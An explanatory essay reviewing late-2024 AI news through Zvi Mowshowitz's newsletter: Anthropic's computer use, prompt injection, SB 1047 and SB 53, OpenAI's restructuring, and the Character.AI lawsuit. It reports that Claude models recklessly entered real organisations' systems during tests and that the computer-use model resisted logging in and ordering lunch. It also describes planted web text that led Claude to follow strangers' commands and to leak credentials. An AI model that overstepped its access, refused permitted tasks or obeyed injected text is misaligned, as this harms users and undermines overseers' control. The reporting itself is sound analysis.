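1. The developer provides a computer, since, as Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, noted, Anthropic does not. The developer's program sends Claude the user's request and a screenshot.
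2. Claude interprets the image and chooses the next action. To click on a button, it has to work out how many pixels across and down the button lies.
3. Claude replies with a command, such as a click at those coordinates or some text to type.
4. The developer's program carries out the command, takes another screenshot and sends it back.
5. The cycle repeats until Claude has finished the task or run out of steps.

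A request to fill in a form might therefore take dozens of rounds, as Claude looks for the data in a spreadsheet, opens a browser, finds the form and fills in the fields one by one. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that training on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, was enough for Claude to handle unfamiliar software. Claude often retried when something went wrong.

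The method's biggest practical flaw, according to Mowshowitz, is that Claude sees a series of still pictures, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. In 2024 it also struggled with scrolling, dragging and zooming. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. In another, it left a programming task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

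On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, Claude succeeded 14.9% of the time using only screenshots. The next-best system managed 7.8%, and people generally score 70% to 75%. Claude reached 22.0% when allowed more steps, so some of its failures had come from running out of steps. Anthropic expected rapid improvement, and when it rewrote its safety policy in 2026, it described computer use as an ordinary ability of language models.

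### Whether Anthropic should have released it

In *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, Mowshowitz found computer use "super exciting" but also frightening, because of the everyday damage it could do and what it implied about later systems. He found it "weird" that Anthropic, the company that talked most about safety, was the first to release it. He thought it would be wonderful if it became safe and reliable, which he called "two huge ifs".

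Anthropic argued in its defence that computer use makes it easier for a model to apply its existing skills but adds little to them. A future model that needed ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards might do much more harm if it could use a computer, so Anthropic thought it better to find the problems while the model was too weak for them to matter much. Mowshowitz considered this reasonable, since any sufficiently advanced model would be able to use a computer if somebody let it, and many people refuse to believe that AI can do something until they see it.

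A reader of the newsletter strengthened the argument for releasing computer use early. If developers keep training more powerful models but make little effort to get the full use out of them, a much stronger model may gain many abilities at once when somebody does make that effort, and nobody will have practiced dealing with weaker versions. An early release makes that jump smaller. The argument assumes that people will use the extra time to fix the problems they find. An early release may also shorten that time by showing competitors what is possible.

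Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, accepted the release and was not worried about Claude 3.5. But he was concerned about the clear path from this product to agents that are smarter than people and can reach all of humanity through the internet.

Mowshowitz's main near-term worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a model will read it, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as material to interpret, and has to infer which to follow. The possible harm grows with the model's access, from a bad summary if it can only summarise a page to the exposure of everything on a computer it controls. Outside researchers showed on the first day that planted text could make Claude carry out a stranger's commands, and Ladish's team found a way to steal login credentials.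 Mowshowitz wrote that as a potential user he was "terrified".

Mowshowitz advised people to limit what Claude could access, especially if they did not plan to watch it. He noticed that even Anthropic's safety-minded staff did not expect to watch it. Amanda Askell, who works there, described asking Claude to check the claims in an essay, leaving to make tea, and returning to find the job done. An agent is most useful when its user can leave it alone, so people were unlikely to keep following advice to supervise it closely.

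Mowshowitz was only mildly worried about deliberate misuse. He expected spammers and hackers to automate what they already did, with a small chance of something worse. Anthropic had built classifiers, programs that detect a particular kind of content, to flag abuse. With an American election two weeks away, it also steered Claude away from posting on social media and using government websites.

Some of the precautions were trained into the model. A developer known as Nearcyan spent eight hours with the new version and eventually got it to order lunch. It resisted logging in to accounts and buying things so strongly that the older model had worked better for this. Nearcyan partly blamed the fear of lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic mainly wanted to stop people from hurting themselves with an unfinished product, though he still wanted it to be able to order lunch.

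Prompt injection remains unsolved. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's current developer guide, warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Anthropic has trained the model to resist and added classifiers that scan each screenshot for suspicious text, but it still advises developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, found that Claude models had recklessly entered real organisations' systems during tests. The early release gave Anthropic two years of experience with these weaknesses, and its defences have improved as a result, though they remain incomplete.

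### The name, the missing Opus and the word "upgrade"

Anthropic gave the new model the same name as the old one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people who wanted to discuss the difference would have to invent their own terms, and suggested 3.5.1 or 3.6. Sam McAllister of Anthropic replied that developers could tell the versions apart by the dates in their full names, and that the company would return to proper numbering with its next models. Mowshowitz accepted this on condition that the next big release was called 4.0, and used "3.5.1" in the meantime. Anthropic has since adopted the small increments Yudkowsky preferred, and a list of models quoted by Willison (2026) includes Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8.

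Claude 3.5 Opus, the larger model Anthropic had told people to expect, did not appear. Observers guessed that it was too expensive to run, too disappointing for its cost, or so capable that it needed more safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the last unlikely. He wanted Anthropic to sell the model anyway, at whatever price covered the cost, because a slightly better answer to an important question can be worth a lot. Anthropic kept the Opus line and released Opus 5 in July 2026. There is some evidence about his pricing argument. Willison cites the payments company Ramp, whose customers spent 8.0% of their Anthropic budget that month on the costly Claude Fable 5 and 28.0% on Opus 4.8. Willison thinks the price put customers off, but the figures also show that a fair number were willing to pay it.

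Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies the personalities of language models, was disturbed that Anthropic called the new Sonnet an "upgrade". Janus found it less anxious than the old one, less preoccupied with ethics and less inclined to refuse requests. Janus liked the new model and did not think it less capable, but to Janus the word implied that Anthropic had taken an existing mind and removed some of its best qualities to fix it. Janus thought it more likely that the two models were separate branches from a common origin.

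Mowshowitz called this "a bizarre thing to worry about", since the old version still existed and developers could still use it. He found this way of thinking confused, and suspected that people were noticing what the new model had lost before they had found out what it could do. His answer only partly addresses Janus, who had objected to a description and also doubted that anyone had altered the old model. His reassurance also depended on Anthropic continuing to run the old version, because users who grow attached to Claude cannot keep a copy of it, as they could with an open model.

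## Regulation, OpenAI's restructuring and the Character.AI lawsuit

In October 2024 Anthropic could rewrite its safety policy as it liked, because no American law required it to have one. California's legislature had passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required anyone who spent over $100 million training a model to write, publish and follow a safety plan, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. According to Global Relay's *Newsom vetoes historic California AI safety bill*, the bill would also have required developers to have a "kill switch" and report on safety to a new state agency, and it would have protected whistleblowers.

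### The veto of SB 1047

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz did not believe this was the real reason. Weeks earlier Newsom had expressed concern about the bill's "chilling effect", and covering small developers too would have widened that effect. Mowshowitz suspected that the veto was really due to lobbying, presidential ambition or a sincere fear of harming the industry.

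The objection has some merit whatever Newsom's motives were. Ashwinee Panda, whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that developers can distil a large model's abilities into a small one, which may cost far less than $100 million. Mowshowitz replied that a law covering small models would probably hold them to absolute standards. The test in SB 1047 was only whether a model enabled harm that people could not have caused without it.

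Newsom also wanted rules that depend on how people use AI, with stricter ones for electrical grids than for customer service. Mowshowitz thought this would fail to prevent a catastrophe, because people can turn a capable general model to any purpose once it is available, and a state can't enforce conditions of use on foreign governments or criminals who have downloaded the weights. A model smarter than people might also cause harm without anyone misusing it, and only the developer can act before any of this happens.

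He expected use-based rules to be expensive as well. Regulators would keep adding to a vague list of things that AI must or must not do, and every business that used AI would have to comply. He cited the European Union's AI Act as an example. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, shared this fear and noted that companies seeking state contracts in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

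Supporters of use-based rules say that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. This argument holds for a persuasive email, which may come from a charity or a swindler. It is less convincing for a model that could help a novice start an epidemic, because punishing the novice afterwards would be too late. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* welcomed the veto, partly out of concern for open-source AI, but its title shows that even some of the bill's opponents expected something worse to follow.

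Mowshowitz cited a poll and share prices as evidence that the bill was reasonable. In the poll, which Ball had helped to word neutrally, 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it, though Mowshowitz granted that few voters had thought about the subject. Technology shares barely moved on September 17, when the bill's chances on the betting market Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%, or after the veto. He concluded that investors did not expect the bill to do the AI industry much harm.

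The share prices prove less than he thought, because they rule out a disaster for the industry but not a moderate cost. If signing the bill would have taken 2% off Nvidia's value, a fall of 26 percentage points in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by about 0.5%, which is too little to notice among ordinary daily movements.

### Transparency and what followed

Two weeks after the post on the veto, in AI #86, Mowshowitz supported a more modest proposal by Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, but both thought the public knew too little about what AI companies were building. They wanted four things from the companies:

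- an announcement when a model in development reaches a major new capability
- publication of the goals and principles that a model's training aims at
- publication of the company's case for believing that a model is safe, with the risks it sees
- protection for employees who report dangers

Mowshowitz added that disclosure must come with a way to intervene. If a company announces that its unreleased model can help make a biological weapon, and nobody has the power to delay the release, the announcement serves only as a warning.

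California has since adopted much of the proposal. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, written by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Jankowski, a commentator, argues that it addressed the specific objections in Newsom's veto message. It did not address the one about small models, because SB 53 also applies only to developers of very large ones. Newsom's willingness to sign it supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that SB 1047's narrow scope was never the real problem. New York passed a similar law that December. SB 53 lets the state fine a company that breaks the rules but doesn't let officials stop a release, so it still lacks Mowshowitz's addition.

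In *AI #88* Mowshowitz attacked a draft Texas bill containing the kind of use-based rules he feared. It would have imposed European-style duties on anyone using AI for "high-risk" purposes. Legislators removed most of those duties before passing the bill in 2025, and the final law mainly forbids deliberate misuse.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could check whether a company's disclosures are true, which the four measures would have left largely to whistleblowers. But after the 2024 veto, Wiener complained that nobody can enforce voluntary commitments.

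### The national security memorandum

On October 24, 2024, the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. Mowshowitz read it as mainly a plan to get the government using AI and to keep American developers competitive. He wrote of its safety section, "It's not where we'd like, but it's there at all." That section made the government's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. He summed up the section on international governance in his table of contents as "Democratic values", which is close to Amodei's coalition of democracies and raises the same question about how excluded countries would respond.

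AI #88 came out five days before the presidential election, and Mowshowitz did not know whether anyone would carry out the plan. He recommended the plan to undecided voters whose main concern was AI, as the most detailed policy statement they would get.

Trump kept Biden's focus on competitiveness more than his other AI priorities. He revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, and in July 2025 his administration published an action plan titled "Winning the Race". The administration kept the AI Safety Institute and its voluntary testing but removed "safety" from its name. International governance initially lost the most support. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris.

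### What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped what each investor could earn. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. By October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and its leaders wanted to turn it into a more conventional business without caps. The nonprofit would receive shares in exchange for what it gave up.

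Reports mentioned a stake for the nonprofit worth $37.5 billion, or about a quarter of the company. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* found that valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, because OpenAI had not disclosed exactly what the nonprofit owned. A tax filing suggested the nonprofit had a right to no more than half of future profits, which would cap that part of its claim at $78.5 billion. Its legal control of the company had additional value. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. Musk was a competitor who was suing OpenAI, so he may have been trying to raise the price OpenAI would have to pay for those assets.

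In "The Mask Comes Off: At What Price?", a post that accompanied AI #87, Mowshowitz concluded that the deal under discussion would be "one of the largest thefts in history", mostly for Microsoft's benefit. His argument depended on the caps on investors' profits, which the financial columnist Matt Levine had estimated at about $272 billion in total, a figure Mowshowitz thought somewhat low. Everything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, so it would get most of the money if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Lifting the caps would give much of that money to investors who had already agreed to do without it, including Microsoft, the largest.

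A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that investors are paid first, up to Levine's $272 billion, and compare the nonprofit's share with the 26% that it eventually received:

| OpenAI's total profits | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
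| $2 trillion | $1,728 billion | $520 billion |

The nonprofit gains from the exchange if total profits stay below about $368 billion and loses if they go higher. Uncertainty about profits increases the expected loss. If OpenAI were sure to earn $500 billion, the exchange would cost the nonprofit $98 billion. If OpenAI instead had a one in four chance of earning $2 trillion and otherwise earned nothing, its average profit would be the same, but the nonprofit's expected loss would be $302 billion. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI as the second kind of bet, and he thinks most of its potential profit is in outcomes where it earns over $1 trillion.

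In December 2024 OpenAI confirmed that its nonprofit would lose its controlling role, arguing that the company's structure put it at a disadvantage against competitors (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control instead. Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* that the fight was far from over, since OpenAI would still remove the caps on investors' profits.

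OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* calls this stake far more than the 10% to 20% first proposed. AI Central's *A Billion-Dollar Myth* describes expert testimony from the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the stake is still smaller than Microsoft's. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz put the loss at over $250 billion and perhaps over $500 billion, though he left the full calculation to others.

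OpenAI defends the restructuring by arguing that the nonprofit keeps control and becomes very rich, while the company can raise the money it needs. Taylor, the board's chair, made this case in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* a month before the deal closed. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the unusual structure. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* points out that Bloomberg had described the October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a round can be oversubscribed even if some investors decline.

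Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but he saw no reason to lift the caps on money already invested. Some of the 2024 investors could ask for their money back if the conversion failed. He thought this was an empty threat, because they had invested at a valuation under $200 billion and the company was now worth $500 billion. A LessWrong commenter replied that a smaller share of a larger company might be worth just as much. That is possible, but in the example with $1 trillion of profits, the restructuring would have to raise total profits to $2.8 trillion for the nonprofit to break even.

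The better charge against the deal is that the nonprofit's board sold a charity's property too cheaply. "Theft" is too strong, because the board approved the deal unanimously and two attorneys general decided not to oppose it after hiring their own financial advisers. Outsiders cannot fully test the charge of underpricing because OpenAI has not published the formula for the additional shares.

Mowshowitz was happier about the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release without considering profits. He called these terms better than he had expected and said they matter more than the money if they last. He doubted they would last, because the two boards were almost identical and, in his view, Sam Altman had captured both.

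### Microsoft's contract and Brundage's departure

AI #87 relayed a New York Times report that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would cut off its access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches the human brain. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The clause was meant to keep a large company from misusing such a machine, but OpenAI's executives had begun to see it as a way to get better terms. They wanted more computing power at lower prices, and Microsoft would not renegotiate.

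Mowshowitz thought Microsoft had planned badly, because the term is vague, OpenAI had a strong incentive to apply it, and it would not be hard to argue that GPT-5 qualified. He quoted a commenter, Dominik Peters, who found it ironic that Microsoft had backed Altman against OpenAI's previous board in 2023 and now had to deal with the replacements. The clause had seemed safe under the previous board because people trusted it to use the clause honestly.

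The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel to confirm any declaration, so the board could no longer decide alone. It also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after such a declaration. But in April 2026 OpenAI negotiated better terms, with a $38 billion limit on the revenue it must share with Microsoft through 2030. Morningstar's *OpenAI is going public as the worst value among its peers* estimates that the limit will save OpenAI at least $70 billion.

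In the same week as the report on the contract, Miles Brundage resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence. He wanted to work on policy from outside the industry, where he could publish more freely and people would have less reason to suspect him of bias. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this.

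Mowshowitz admired the statement but worried that OpenAI badly needed Brundage's voice inside the company. He also found it hard to reconcile the resignation with Brundage's advice that others consider working there. Brundage seemed to think that technical safety research is best done inside a lab and policy work outside it. OpenAI disbanded his team, and he has since founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

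### The Character.AI lawsuit

Character.AI runs a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued the company. She alleged that he had become dependent on the service and that his mental health had declined after he began using it.

Mowshowitz separated three questions in AI #87. One was how a chatbot should respond when someone talks about suicide. He thought it should try to dissuade the person and suggest sources of help, but should not end the conversation or report it, because people need somewhere they can speak openly. He believed that companies care more about avoiding blame than about preventing deaths. At first he mostly excused Character.AI, since the chatbot had at least sometimes tried to dissuade the boy, and he did not blame it for misunderstanding their last exchange. The complaint made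 him less sure, because it appeared to show that the chatbot had repeatedly returned to the subject and had not always discouraged the boy.

The complaint also contained a lot of sexual content, and the boy had not been trying to get around any filter. Mowshowitz called some of it unacceptable and said the company should have had defences against it. He worried more about the boy's dependence, because teenagers can find far more explicit material elsewhere on the internet. That comparison leaves out how a chatbot answers the child personally and can make the material part of what feels like a relationship.

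Mowshowitz was most concerned about compulsive use. The complaint described hours of daily use, lost sleep and resistance to any attempt to take the service away. He wondered what kept bringing people back. He compared the case with earlier alarms about video games and music, where things had also sometimes ended badly, but did not decide whether chatbots are worse.

He ridiculed parts of the complaint, including its claim that even the most sophisticated children could hardly tell the chatbots from reality. Some of his jokes are out of place in a discussion of a child's death. But he changed his mind as he read, and concluded that "a lot did indeed go very wrong". He also said the case could lead to harsh laws.

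In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed. That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle the case along with several similar ones. A California law that took effect that month deals with all three of Mowshowitz's questions and is narrower than the harsh laws he had feared. It requires companion chatbots to follow a protocol when users express suicidal thoughts. For users known to be minors, operators must also limit sexual content and provide regular reminders to take a break.

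Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Forty-two attorneys general then objected to a sale of its users' conversations. In December the company said a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18.
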